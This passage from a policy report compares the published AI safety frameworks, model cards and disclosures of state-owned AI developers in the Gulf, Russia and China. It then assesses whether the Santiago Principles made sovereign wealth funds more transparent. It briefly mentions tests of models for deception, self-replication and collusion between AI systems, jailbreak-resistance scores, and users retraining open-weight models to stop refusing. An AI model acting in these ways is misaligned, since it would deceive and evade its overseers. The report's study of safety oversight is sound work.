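Only one of the two Abu Dhabi signatories had published a framework. Two signatories are too few to show whether state ownership affects publication, and private developers in France, the United States and China had also missed the deadline. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework.

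A developer can have a framework without following it. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) checked five American signatories with published frameworks. It rated two as having substantially carried theirs out and one as still in progress, and could not tell for the other two. The top rating relied on the companies' own answers to a survey.

### G42's framework

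G42 published its framework a few days before the French summit, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025). METR and SaferAI, a French non-profit that studies how AI developers manage risk, helped G42 write it.

G42's framework has two capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs much stronger safeguards. One is for biological weapons and the other is for cyberattacks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the biological threshold, which a model crosses if it enables someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon, or if it helps design new weapons that could do substantially more damage. G42 lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation as thresholds it might add later.

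G42 tests a model throughout its development and use. The riskier the model, the higher the levels of protection it needs, on two separate scales:

| Level | Protection against misuse | Protection against theft of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic safeguards | None needed; G42 may release the model openly |
| 2 | Live monitoring, filters on what users ask, detection of unusual behaviour | Access controls and simulated attacks |
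| 3 | Attempts by testers to break the safeguards, release in stages | Encryption, and access only with several people's approval |
| 4 | Maximum safeguards | Maximum security |

The decision to put a model at security level 1 matters most, because it allows G42 to publish the weights. If G42 underestimates a model's abilities and publishes its weights, it can't recall them, and the higher security levels can't protect them. Neither threshold has a test score attached, so an outsider who knew a model's results still couldn't be certain whether it had crossed one.

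G42 put a four-person governance board in charge of the framework. A G42 press release names the members as Andrew Jackson, the chief responsible AI officer, who leads it; Alexander Trafton, the head of technology risk; Martin Edelman, the general counsel; and Adele O'Herlihy, the head of responsible AI. Because the names are public, outsiders know whom to ask when something goes wrong. But all four work for G42, and none is independent of the company's owners.

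The press release also promises annual external reviews and a transparency report with "key safety insights and risk assessments". The reviews would be the most valuable part for outsiders because they are a form of external validation, a check by a body that the assessed organisation does not control.

### How the framework compares with private ones

METR checked the twelve published frameworks for nine common elements, including capability thresholds, conditions for halting development and a schedule for testing. G42's framework has all nine, as do those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The other six lack at least one.

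In December 2025, researchers assessed the same twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100%, and marked down vague promises such as "we may consider". G42 came third, behind Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Part of the framework | G42 | Median of the twelve | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
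| Identifying risks | 17% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) |
| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 18% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) |
| Reducing risks | 24% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) |
| Governance | 38% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) |
| Overall | 24% | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) |

G42's rank is mostly due to its governance score, which was higher than that of every developer except Anthropic. It scored about average on identifying and analysing risks. It was also one of only three developers to score above 10% for explaining why it left some risks out.

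SaferAI contributed to G42's framework, and the researchers graded frameworks using a version of SaferAI's approach, so G42 may have written its framework with similar criteria in mind. The researchers disclosed SaferAI's role. They also assumed that developers would keep every promise, so a developer that ignored its well-written framework would score higher than one with careful tests and a poor framework. The scores are therefore evidence that a state-owned developer can write a better framework than Google DeepMind's or Microsoft's, but not that it manages risk better.

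### What G42 reported in October 2025

G42 published its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) eight months after the framework, which kept one of its promises, and said it would update the report every year. The report describes committees and procedures in fair detail but gives much less information about what they have done.

| Promise in February 2025 | Evidence in October 2025 | Kept? |
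|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report | The report itself | Yes |
| Share key safety insights and risk assessments | Describes how assessments work but gives no results for any frontier model | Partly at best |
| Have an external review every year | "We will conduct annual external governance audits" | Not yet shown |
| Run a board to oversee the framework | Describes a committee with this role but names no members and no decisions | Partly shown |
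| Test for biological and cyber abilities | Describes testing in general but gives no results for either threshold | Not shown |
| Investigate incidents | Says that procedures are being put in place; reports no incidents | Not shown |

G42 had until February 2026 to complete its first external review, so the missing review did not yet break its promise. The missing test results are harder to excuse. G42 could have said, without publishing anything dangerous, that it had tested a particular model for help with biological weapons and that the model fell below the threshold. Outsiders can't tell from the report whether G42 has ever run such a test.

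G42 lists 23 initiatives for putting its principles into practice, including external audits and incident reporting. It says that many are underway and the rest will follow, but doesn't specify which have started. The top oversight body, an executive council, had terms of reference and was "ready to actively engage", so it had apparently not begun its work. G42 had planned to set up its governance structures within the framework's first six months, which ended in August.

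On paper, a review committee can halt a project in extreme cases, and a model needs the committees' approval before release. G42 calls the review committee independent, but it is part of the company, and the executive council above it gets its authority from the chief executive. The council is supposed to report to G42's board and, when required, to its shareholders. The report gives no example of a project that a committee stopped or changed. Even one example with the project's name removed would be better evidence that the committees use their powers than more description of procedures.

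Some of G42's disclosures are more concrete. G42 reports that 92% of its full-time employees have completed basic training on AI risks. It has an anonymous hotline for staff and partners, managed by an outside company. It gives suppliers a checklist of more than 40 questions about the AI they sell to G42. G42 companies have also published two public leaderboards, one for medical models and one for Arabic models, which score answers on qualities including safety and honesty. These disclosures about ordinary products are useful, but they don't address the severe risks that the Seoul commitments cover.

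The report also acknowledges that the UAE's AI ministry, which is hardly independent of G42's owners, oversees AI. A second transparency report was due around October 2026. Whether it includes test results and external review findings will be a better sign of G42's openness than the first report was.

### What TII, MBZUAI, HUMAIN and Sber publish

METR's comparison of December 2025 lists twelve developers with published frameworks, and none of the other main state-owned developers in the Gulf and Russia is among them. This is strong evidence that TII had no framework by then, because TII had promised one and METR was checking. It is weaker evidence about MBZUAI, HUMAIN and Sber, which never signed the commitments. METR could have missed a framework written in Arabic or Russian.

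All four developers publish technical information about at least some of their models. They usually publish a model card, a short document that describes a model's purpose, training and limits, and often add a longer technical report. They have commercial reasons to publish this information, because people are unlikely to download a model that nobody has explained.

**TII** publishes model cards for its Falcon models. In the 2023 card for Falcon 180B, TII warns that the model repeats stereotypes common on the internet and advises against using it in a product without first assessing the risks. This leaves much of the safety work to the people who download the model. That may be reasonable for a hospital building its own tool, but it does nothing about someone who downloads the model to misuse it. TII's licence forbids harmful uses, but TII has no practical way to find out who breaks it.

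TII's model cards partly meet another of the Seoul commitments, to report publicly what models can and can't do and how people should use them. TII has not published a framework or said publicly why it missed the deadline, so outsiders don't know whether it thinks its models are too weak to need a framework.

**MBZUAI** is the most open of the four about how it trains models. It has published training data and code as well as weights for its K2 family, so other researchers can study where a model's behaviour comes from. Its September 2025 technical report on the first K2 Think model also gives safety scores from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.83 for refusing high-risk requests, 0.89 for staying safe through a long conversation, 0.72 for resisting tricks that get round its safeguards, and 0.56 for cybersecurity and data protection.

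MBZUAI deserves credit for publishing that last, mediocre score. But these tests measure whether a model refuses to help, while a dangerous-capability test measures how much it could help if it didn't refuse. This matters for a model with public weights, because users can train it to stop refusing. A model with a perfect refusal score could still be dangerous if it were able to explain how to make a biological weapon. Nor is a model necessarily dangerous because it refuses nothing, since it might lack the knowledge needed to cause harm.

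**HUMAIN** offers a small version of ALLaM for download, with a model card. Researchers at the Saudi Data and AI Authority described the ALLaM family in a 2024 paper. HUMAIN's chat app, which opened to the public in August 2025, uses a larger version, so the downloadable model is only a rough guide to what the public is using. HUMAIN might have to publish more if it sells shares as planned, because a prospectus normally has to describe the main risks to the business, though these would be risks to investors and might not include harm to anyone else.

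**Sber** publishes model cards and weights for several GigaChat models. The bank also has AI ethics principles and signed a Russian industry code of ethics in 2021. Like the early parts of G42's report, these principles and the code cover values such as fairness and human control. They don't set a threshold at which Sber would withhold a model, so an outsider could not use them to show that Sber had broken a commitment.

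It is harder to find out whether any of the four has run dangerous-capability tests or recorded serious incidents. METR's list covers only frameworks, and no international body collects incident reports from state-owned developers. Private developers also choose what to reveal, but the public often learns about their tests from customers, outside testers or former staff. Outsiders can also test the models these developers have released, though they can't see the tests done before release.

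### China

China requires developers to tell the state a great deal, but the state publishes very little of it. Since August 2023, a developer offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The rules apply to both state-owned and private developers. Shanghai AI Laboratory's Intern model was among the first to gain approval.

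A technical document that a Chinese standards committee issued in February 2024 describes the assessment. Developers need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 types of risk, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. They also need at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. The document advises developers to pay attention to longer-term dangers such as biological weapons and models that deceive people, but prescribes no test for them.

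The administration publishes lists of registered services, of which there were 346 by the end of March 2025. Each entry gives basic details, such as the service's name and the company behind it. Only the developer and the government see the test results. The public therefore knows that a registered model passed, which is more than it knows about most models in the Gulf, but not how well the model did or which questions it failed.

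In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments drawn up by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which has close links to the industry ministry. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them and be more open about what the models can do. The commitments resemble those made in Seoul, but they don't require a company to publish risk thresholds or to stop development if a model crosses one.

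The most detailed safety document from any state-owned developer comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory. In July 2025, the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing company that works on AI safety, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It uses two kinds of threshold. A "yellow line" is an early warning, and a "red line" marks a risk that nobody should accept. The lines divide models into three zones:

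- **Green:** the developer can release the model and keep monitoring it.
- **Yellow:** the developer needs stronger safeguards and should limit the release.
- **Red:** the developer should suspend development, release or both.

To decide where a model belongs, testers consider the setting in which people will use it, who or what might cause harm, and which of the model's abilities would make the harm possible.

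The laboratory then published results, which G42 had not done. It tested a range of recent models, including some from other developers, for seven dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for manipulation, because they were good at changing people's minds. For biological and chemical weapons, the laboratory could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone too.

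This work shows that at least one state-owned developer has tested for severe risks and published what it found. However, the framework is largely a set of recommendations for all developers, so it isn't clear whether the laboratory has committed to suspending its own Intern models if they cross a red line. The laboratory is also missing from METR's comparison, which came out five months later, so a developer's absence from that list doesn't mean it has published nothing important.

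China's central state enterprises publish less about severe risks. China Telecom's TeleAI releases its models' weights, along with technical reports that mostly describe training and performance. China Telecom's shares trade in Hong Kong, where the stock exchange requires an annual report on environmental, social and governance matters. Outsiders can read this report and question a company officer about it, but the exchange doesn't require it to include results from AI safety tests.

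### The index that leaves them out

The best-known grades for AI safety, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), cover none of these developers. The index, published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts gave the grades after reading public documents and the companies' survey answers. The institute is an American non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI.

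| Company | Overall grade | Score (out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D | D |
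| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

No government holds a majority stake in any of the nine companies, though Chinese city governments hold minority stakes in Z.ai. The institute chose companies mainly by how highly their models ranked on a public leaderboard in April 2026, and made sure to include at least one from each of North America, Europe and Asia. State-owned developers are missing because their models are too weak, not because the institute excluded them for being state-owned. It plans to cover more regions in future.

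Leaving out weaker models makes sense if the aim is to watch the most dangerous ones, but it means that nobody grades a state-owned developer in this way until it has caught up, when its owner may be least willing to accept criticism. The indicators would also need changes for state-owned developers. The one on company structure, for example, covers legal commitments to put safety ahead of profit. A government research institute that makes no profit could do well on it even if its owner put national prestige ahead of safety.

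TII might also object to how the index treats models with public weights. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports a similar complaint from Mistral, which argued that its customers can build in the safety controls they need. Axios also notes that several of the graders are prominent critics of the AI industry. Mistral is right that customers can add controls, but criminals can remove them just as easily. Mistral also still had not published the framework it promised in Seoul.

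The grades show that the private standard is low. The best company got a C+, and no company got above a D+ for its plans to control AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not published a framework when the institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026. The institute attributes their grades largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own efforts, and the same would probably be true of a grade for TeleAI.

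The leading private developers have also gone back on some of their promises. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. The original pledges were closely related to a central Seoul commitment, in which signatories agreed not to develop a model whose risks they couldn't control. A fair comparison would therefore measure G42's unfulfilled promises against private developers' actual record.

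Outsiders noticed that the four companies had weakened their pledges because they could compare the old frameworks with the new ones. They could do the same with G42's framework, but TII had published no framework that they could hold it to.

### Five kinds of disclosure

The table compares seven state-owned developers on five items that an outsider might look for. If an item is missing from a particular source, the table gives the source and its date. "Not established" is a weaker finding, which means that public evidence doesn't show whether the developer has published the item.

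| Developer | Safety framework | Model cards or technical reports | Results of dangerous-capability tests | Incident reports | Named officer responsible for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | Yes, February 2025 | Yes, for Jais | None in its transparency report, October 2025 | None in its transparency report, October 2025 | Andrew Jackson, February 2025 |
| TII | None on METR's list, December 2025 | Yes | Not established | Not established | Not established |
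| MBZUAI | None in METR's comparison, December 2025 | Yes, with training data and code for K2 | Refusal tests only, in the K2 Think report, September 2025 | Not established | Not established |
| HUMAIN | None in METR's comparison, December 2025 | Yes, for a small ALLaM model | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Sber | None in METR's comparison, December 2025 | Yes | Not established | Not established | Not established |
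| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Yes, July 2025, as recommendations for all developers | Yes | Yes, July 2025 | Not established | Not established |
| China Telecom (TeleAI) | None in METR's comparison, December 2025 | Yes | Not established | Not established | Not established |

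## Did the Santiago Principles make sovereign funds more open?

The Santiago Principles are a voluntary code of 24 principles that a group of sovereign wealth funds wrote in 2008 with help from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Like the Seoul commitments on AI, the code depends on self-disclosure by organisations that answer to governments. It is much older than the Seoul commitments, so outsiders have had time to check what its signatories did.

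On average, sovereign funds became more open after 2007, but it is much less clear that the Santiago Principles were the reason. Some of the most open funds have since left the organisation that promotes the principles.

### From a ports dispute to a code

In early 2006 DP World, a port company that the government of Dubai controls, bought the British firm P&O, which held contracts to run terminals in several American ports. The Bush administration had approved the deal, but many members of Congress called it a threat to national security, and a House committee voted 62 to 2 to stop it. DP World responded by selling the American contracts to an arm of the insurer AIG. The year before, similar opposition had ended a Chinese state oil company's bid for the American firm Unocal.

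Neither buyer was a sovereign wealth fund, but high oil prices and Asian export earnings were making such funds much richer. Politicians in the countries where the funds invested feared that the governments that owned them would use them to gain influence over banks, energy companies or infrastructure. Many funds published too little for outsiders to tell whether this was happening.

The US Treasury worried instead that Congress would start shutting out foreign money. *The origin of Santiago Principles®* quotes Clay Lowery, a senior Treasury official at the time, recalling "an absolute storm of protest" over DP World. This history, by the funds' own association, the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds (IFSWF), relies on interviews with people who took part.

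In 2007 the Treasury asked two long-established funds, the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA) and Singapore's GIC, to help draft standards. ADIA had its own reason to agree. Hamad al Suwaidi, who represented Abu Dhabi, told IFSWF's interviewers that host countries might misunderstand the funds and pass new rules against them. In March 2008 the three published nine short principles, five for funds and four for the countries where funds invest.

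The IMF then convened a working group of funds from 26 countries, chaired by al Suwaidi and an IMF official. The group first met on 30 April 2008, agreed on the text in Santiago, Chile, in September and presented it in Washington on 11 October. The funds set up IFSWF in April 2009 to promote the code.

The group found disclosure the hardest subject to settle. A 1982 Kuwaiti law forbids staff of the Kuwait Investment Authority from revealing information about its assets without written permission from its chairman, the finance minister. Kuwait therefore proposed that funds follow the principles only where domestic law allowed, and the others agreed after two days of discussion. The code's opening text makes every principle voluntary and "subject to home country laws, regulations, requirements and obligations".

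That concession probably kept Kuwait and others in the group, but it left a large loophole. The government that owns a fund usually writes the laws that apply to it, so it can exempt the fund from any principle by passing a secrecy law.

### Disclosure in return for access

The funds offered to disclose more about themselves and expected recipient countries to keep their markets open in return. Dixon, in *The Santiago Principles® Face Their Biggest Test Yet*, describes the recipient countries' side of this exchange as an "implicit promise". An official of the Kuwaiti fund told IFSWF that the code was "more of a comfort document for recipient countries".

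The nine principles of March 2008 set out in one text what both the funds and the recipient countries should do. The IMF's group then wrote standards for the funds while the OECD wrote separate guidance for recipient countries, in what slides from the Norwegian Ministry of Finance describe as parallel processes. As a result, the Santiago Principles don't give a fund that follows them a right to invest anywhere. No recipient country said how much a fund had to publish to gain access, either.

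It is also hard to tell whether the promise of disclosure gave sovereign funds better access to investments in the early years, because the financial crisis had already done so. Western banks were short of capital and sovereign funds had plenty. ADIA put $7.5 billion into Citigroup in November 2007, almost a year before the code existed.

### What the principles ask for

The code has three parts, followed by a final principle on regular review.

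| Part | What a fund should do | What the code leaves to the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis and purpose (principles 1–5) | Disclose its legal structure, its purpose, where its money comes from and its general approach to withdrawals | It can give its statistics to its owner alone |
| Governance (6–17) | Separate the owner's role from the managers', prepare an annual report, have an audit and disclose "relevant financial information" | It decides which information is relevant, and can keep the annual report and audit private |
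| Investment and risk (18–23) | Describe its investment policy, invest on "economic and financial grounds" and manage its risks | It chooses how much detail to give, and can report its results to its owner alone |
| Review (24) | Review regularly how it applies the code | It can do the review itself |

Only nine of the 24 principles call for a fund to make anything public. Under Principle 11, for example, a fund should prepare an annual report "in a timely fashion" but need not publish it. In a 2015 assessment of 60 funds, the average score was 89% for having regular audits but 58% for publishing them.

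Principle 17, on financial information, is the weakest for outsiders. Edwin Truman, an economist and former US Treasury official who called for a code in 2007, points out in an essay for IFSWF that the principle does not cover a fund's total size, its individual investments or the currencies it holds. Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi fund that owns part of G42, is now a member of IFSWF, but it can keep the size of that stake secret and still follow the code.

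Some of the principles would be more useful for understanding why a government had bought an AI company. Under principle 19, a fund that invests for reasons other than financial return should set out those reasons publicly in its investment policy. Under principle 21, it should disclose its general approach to voting its shares. But the code applies to the fund and not to the companies it owns, so a fund could follow all 24 principles while an AI developer it controlled published nothing about safety.

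### Who checks

Each full member of the forum writes a self-assessment explaining how it applies each principle. IFSWF asks members to revise these every three years and publishes them on its website. Its staff check that each member has completed the document and followed the guidelines, which members wrote with Tufts University. According to IFSWF's *Self-Assessment FAQs*, "there is no external oversight of the process", although some members pay a third party to audit their self-assessments.

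The forum does not score the answers either. It argues that a score would be subjective because the funds are so different. This is a reasonable argument, since a fund that saves oil revenue for a bad year has little in common with a holding company that owns an airline and a telephone network. But the forum also says that there is no "right" way to apply the principles, which makes it hard to count any answer as a failure.

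IFSWF's review of the 2019 round found that members had become more likely to respond formally to every principle, even if only to report that the matter was under review. This makes the documents easier to compare, but a fund that says it is still reviewing a principle has not shown that it complies.

In October 2023, twenty economists and other specialists, including Truman and the forum's first chief executive, signed Global SWF's *Call for Action* (2023), an open letter asking for a new code. The letter complained that several funds, including some with past or present seats on the forum's board, had yet to publish an annual report or meaningful financial data. It also pointed to a possible conflict of interest, because the forum depends on its members' fees and would lose money by expelling a fund. These fees came to $1.1 million in 2022, or about $30,000 per full member. Global SWF,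 a research company, has its own commercial interest, since it runs a rival scoreboard.

### What outside assessments found

Behrendt (2010), in *Sovereign Wealth Funds and the Santiago Principles*, checked how fully the 26 signatories were following the code about 18 months after they had agreed on it. Only four were close to following all of it. Funds from more democratic countries had adopted significantly more of the code, but a country's level of economic development made little difference.

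The forum published the results of its members' self-assessments in July 2011, using answers from 21 members. Bagnall and Truman (2011), in *IFSWF Report on Compliance with the Santiago Principles*, found that the forum's report "somewhat exaggerated" compliance and did not reveal that some funds were well behind the rest. They still judged the report credible, partly because the forum was frank about problems in interpreting the answers. Self-assessment produced real information, but the forum's summary hid the members that outsiders most needed to know about.

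Truman's scoreboard, which rates funds on what they make public, gives the longest record of their openness. *Uneven Progress on Sovereign Wealth Fund Transparency and Accountability* (Stone and Truman 2016) presents the 2015 edition, which scored 60 funds, and concludes that many fell short of what their citizens should expect. The average score was 62%. Norway's fund scored highest, at 98%, and Equatorial Guinea's lowest, at 11%.

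Nine government pension funds averaged 87%, according to Milhench's Reuters report on the study. These funds are also large public investors, but the Santiago Principles were not written for them. A likely reason for their higher score is that they answer to people who expect a pension from them.

The scores have risen over time. The table covers the 33 funds that Truman scored in all four editions from 2007 to 2015, grouped by whether they belonged to the forum at the end of the period.

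| Funds | 2007 | 2009 | 2012 | 2015 | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 forum members | 56% | 63% | 64% | 74% | 18 |
| 11 non-members | 41% | 48% | 48% | 54% | 13 |
| All 33 | 51% | 58% | 59% | 67% | 16 |

*Sovereign wealth funds are growing more slowly* (Maire, Mazarei and Truman, 2021) scored 64 funds and found that the average score had risen again since 2015, but that governance problems remained.

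### Did the code cause the gains?

Nearly half of the improvement came between the 2007 and 2009 editions. Truman's essay counts this as progress made before the code's release, but the later scores date from 2009, so some of it may have come just afterwards. Either way, the funds had little time to put the code into practice. They were under pressure from Congress, the Treasury, the press and Truman's scoreboard, and the code was also a product of that pressure.

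The average barely changed over the next three years, when the code should have had its clearest effect. This fits the view in the 2014 article *Enhancing the Transparency Dialogue in the "Santiago Principles" for Sovereign Wealth Funds* that compliance had been slow and the code had arguably not made funds more transparent.

Non-members also improved, by 13 points. If members would have gained as much without joining, membership accounts for at most 5 of their 18 points. Until 2012, members gained 8 points and non-members gained 7. Members then gained another 10 points by 2015, while non-members gained 6. Truman suggests that the forum had become more active in promoting self-assessments by then.

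This comparison may understate the forum's effect, because the code showed every finance ministry what a respectable fund was supposed to publish and so may have influenced funds that never joined. Two other problems could make the effect look larger than it was. Truman's team used the members' self-assessments as a source for the scores, so a fund could gain points by writing down arrangements it already had. A fund that wants to be open is also more likely to join.

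In *Sovereign Wealth Fund Transparency and Accountability Explored*, Truman (2017) used regressions to try to separate the possible causes. Members scored about 14 points higher than non-members in 2015. The article describes this gap as statistically insignificant in one passage and highly significant in another, but the regression supports the second description. Even so, membership explained only about a tenth of the variation in scores. In his later essay for the forum, Truman reported that pressure from within a fund's own country had the strongest influence. That agrees with Behrendt's finding about democracy, and it suggests that a code is less likely to open up funds in countries where citizens can't demand answers.

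The best apparent evidence for the forum comes from two African funds, but their scores would probably have risen anyway, because both funds were new in 2012 and had hardly had time to publish anything. Nigeria's score rose from 18% to 76% between 2012 and 2015, and Nigeria joined in 2014. Angola's rose from 15% to 67%. Angola also gives reason for caution about what the scores mean, because the president's son chaired its fund for most of the period in which its score was rising.

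Members didn't seem to think the code impressed anyone. Stone and Truman checked the 32 members' websites and found that only 20 mentioned the forum and only six had posted their self-assessments. If following the code had helped funds win deals, more would surely have advertised it.

### Abu Dhabi

The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA) is the best-known case of a secretive fund that began to publish. The emirate founded ADIA in 1976 to invest its oil revenue, and for three decades outsiders could only guess at what it owned. In March 2010, about a year after the forum began, ADIA published its first annual review, and it has published one every year since. The first review gave average yearly returns over 20 and 30 years and the minimum and maximum share of its money that could go into each type of asset. It also described how the fund made decisions.

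The timing suggests that the code helped. ADIA had co-written the first draft, and al Suwaidi had chaired the group that finished it, so continuing to publish nothing would have been embarrassing. But al Suwaidi said ADIA took part because it feared new restrictions on its investments, and that fear could have led it to publish a review even if there had been no code.

ADIA does not publish the total value of its assets, and its reviews give long-run average returns instead of each year's return. In 2015, seven years after it helped write the Santiago Principles, it scored 58%, slightly below the average for all 60 funds.

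Other funds in Abu Dhabi had very different scores, although the same ruling family controlled them all. Mubadala scored 68% without belonging to the forum at the time. It had sold bonds to international investors, who expect audited accounts from a borrower. The Abu Dhabi Investment Council, which wasn't a member either, scored 33%. A government can evidently accept openness in one of its funds and secrecy in another. Mubadala's case also suggests that lenders can get a fund to disclose more than a voluntary code does.

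### Libya

Muammar Gaddafi's government set up the Libyan Investment Authority (LIA) in 2006. The LIA took part in the working group that wrote the Santiago Principles, but it was poorly prepared to follow them. In early 2008 it paid Goldman Sachs about $1.2 billion for derivatives that turned out to be worthless. It later sued the bank in London, arguing that its own staff had not understood what they were buying, and lost the case in 2016.

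Libya's state investors suffered from corruption as well as inexperience. Société Générale, a French bank, admitted in a 2018 settlement with American prosecutors that it had paid a middleman who bribed Libyan officials. The bribes helped it win business from Libyan state investors between 2004 and 2009, and the code was written during that period. A fund that really kept its managers independent and dealt with outsiders on "economic and financial grounds", as principles 9 and 14 require, would have been harder to exploit.

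The Libyan Investment Authority (LIA) endorsed the principles without anyone first checking whether it met them. The United Nations froze most of its foreign assets in 2011, during the uprising against Gaddafi, and rival boards later fought for control of the fund. In 2015 the LIA scored 23%, ahead of only Equatorial Guinea's fund. Two years later it was one of two forum members that had never completed a self-assessment. Truman called this understandable while the assets were frozen. But a freeze doesn't stop a fund from describing its board, so the dispute over who ran the fund seems a better excuse.

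The LIA published its first self-assessment in the 2019 round. IFSWF's *Sovereign Wealth Funds Reach Disclosure Milestone* reported in January 2020 that all 34 full members had completed one, more than eleven years after the funds agreed on the code. The forum had kept the LIA as a member before it published one, and still listed it as a full member in April 2026.

The forum's members included both a fund that published meaningful information about itself and one that published almost nothing for years, so outsiders could not tell how open a fund was just from knowing that it had signed.

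### Why Norway could leave

Norway's fund is the largest in the world and one of the most open. It discloses every company it invests in and the size of each stake. Norway helped write the code but left the forum in 2016. A senior official in its finance ministry said the forum "has not met our expectations" because members were making too little progress in applying the principles.

Norway's Ministry of Finance still "fully supports these principles", according to its *Government Pension Fund and the Santiago principles* (2023), and it still publishes its own self-assessments. It can do this because the fund's openness comes from Norwegian law and questions from parliament. Leaving didn't make the fund more secretive or, as far as anyone can tell, less welcome abroad.

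Chile, whose capital gave the principles their name, has also left, according to Global SWF's letter. IFSWF's list of full members includes no funds from Chile or Norway. Chile's reasons for leaving are less clear than Norway's. Its two funds scored 91% and 88% in 2015.

Singapore's Temasek, another founding member with a fairly high score, also withdrew. Truman heard that its managers had never regarded it as a sovereign wealth fund and had joined only because the government insisted.

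Fifteen former signatories are no longer members. In the scoreboard's 2019 edition, the seven founding funds that had left scored higher, on average, than the remaining members. Funds with below-average scores have also left, including ones from Equatorial Guinea, Bahrain and Russia.

A well-run fund gains little from membership, because investors and governments can read its accounts and don't need the forum to vouch for it. A badly run fund gains more, because it appears on the same list as Norway's fund. If the forum lets badly run funds stay, well-run funds have less reason to remain, and each one that leaves makes the list less valuable as a sign of quality. The forum could have stopped this by suspending members that didn't comply, but it would have lost fees and the chance to influence the funds that most needed to improve.

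The departures also reduced the pressure on the remaining members. A voluntary code without inspectors depends heavily on members caring what their peers think, and Norway, the member with the best record, had left.

### The code and market access today

The code's 24 principles have not changed since 2008, but many of the newer funds exist to develop industries at home, and its drafters were thinking mainly of funds that invested abroad. Invest in Spain's *Sovereign Wealth Funds 2026* (2026) counts 109 active funds with more than $15 trillion. The forum has 38 full members.

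The forum still defends the principles. In *Understanding the Santiago Principles®* (2025), Das, an adviser to the forum, argues that critics wrongly treat them as "mere transparency guidelines" when they are a broader system of governance. That description is fair, since much of the text deals with who makes decisions and how. But outsiders can judge a fund's governance only from what it discloses, so weak disclosure makes it hard to check whether the fund follows the other principles.

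The other half of the bargain, access to foreign markets in return for openness, has weakened too. In his 2025 article on the forum's website, Dixon writes that even the highest standards of governance "may not be enough to guarantee access to key markets". Governments have tightened their reviews of foreign investment, especially when the investor belongs to a state. Dixon concludes that the funds should follow the principles even more closely, to keep what trust they can. A fund's managers might reasonably conclude instead that there is less point in disclosing more if it no longer secures access.

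Following the Santiago Principles counts for little in American national security reviews of foreign investment. The United States exempts some investors from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand from parts of the review, but it has no exemption for funds that follow the principles.

A fund also does not have to belong to the forum to invest in America. Saudi Arabia's PIF, the majority owner of HUMAIN, is not on the forum's list of full members. In 2025, it and two partners agreed to buy the American video game company Electronic Arts for $55 billion.

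IFSWF's *Concentration and Convergence* (2026) reports that the share of sovereign funds' disclosed direct investments going to the United States rose from about 28% in 2021 to over 41% in 2025. The forum interprets this as a move towards "trusted markets" in a more dangerous world, but acknowledges that strong American share prices could also explain it. The United States, whose hostility to DP World led to the code, is now the funds' main destination, and it admits them under its own rules.

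## What did the codes for state enterprises add?

The Santiago Principles cover sovereign wealth funds but not the companies those funds own, so they leave out most of the decisions that can hurt someone. A fund that chooses badly usually loses money, while a state oil company can spill oil and a state-owned AI developer can publish the weights of a model that nobody tested properly.

Managers of companies that run valuable operations have chances to take bribes when their companies sign contracts and sell goods. When the OECD reviewed 427 foreign bribery cases in 2014, it found that employees of state enterprises were the most common recipients, in 27% of cases.

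Two codes deal with operating companies. The OECD's guidelines for state-owned enterprises set out how a government should behave as an owner in any industry. The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) covers only oil, gas and mining, but it sends people from outside the country to check compliance.

### The OECD's advice to owners

The OECD first published its guidelines in 2005 and revised them in 2015 and 2024. The current text is part of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2015).

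Managers of a state enterprise usually have little to fear from bankruptcy or a takeover, and they answer to a long chain of people in the ministry, the government and the legislature who may have conflicting interests. The OECD wants the state to act as a well-informed shareholder that sets clear goals and then leaves the managers alone. The law journal article *Governing the good state shareholder* (2018) points out that the OECD's guidelines work by changing how the shareholder itself is organised and makes decisions.

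| Subject | What the OECD recommends | What this would mean for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Owner and regulator | Separate ownership from regulation and policy-making | The officials who write the AI rules would not also run the developer |
| Board | Appoint independent directors, and keep out politicians who can materially influence the company's operating conditions | Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs Abu Dhabi's AI council, would not also chair G42 |
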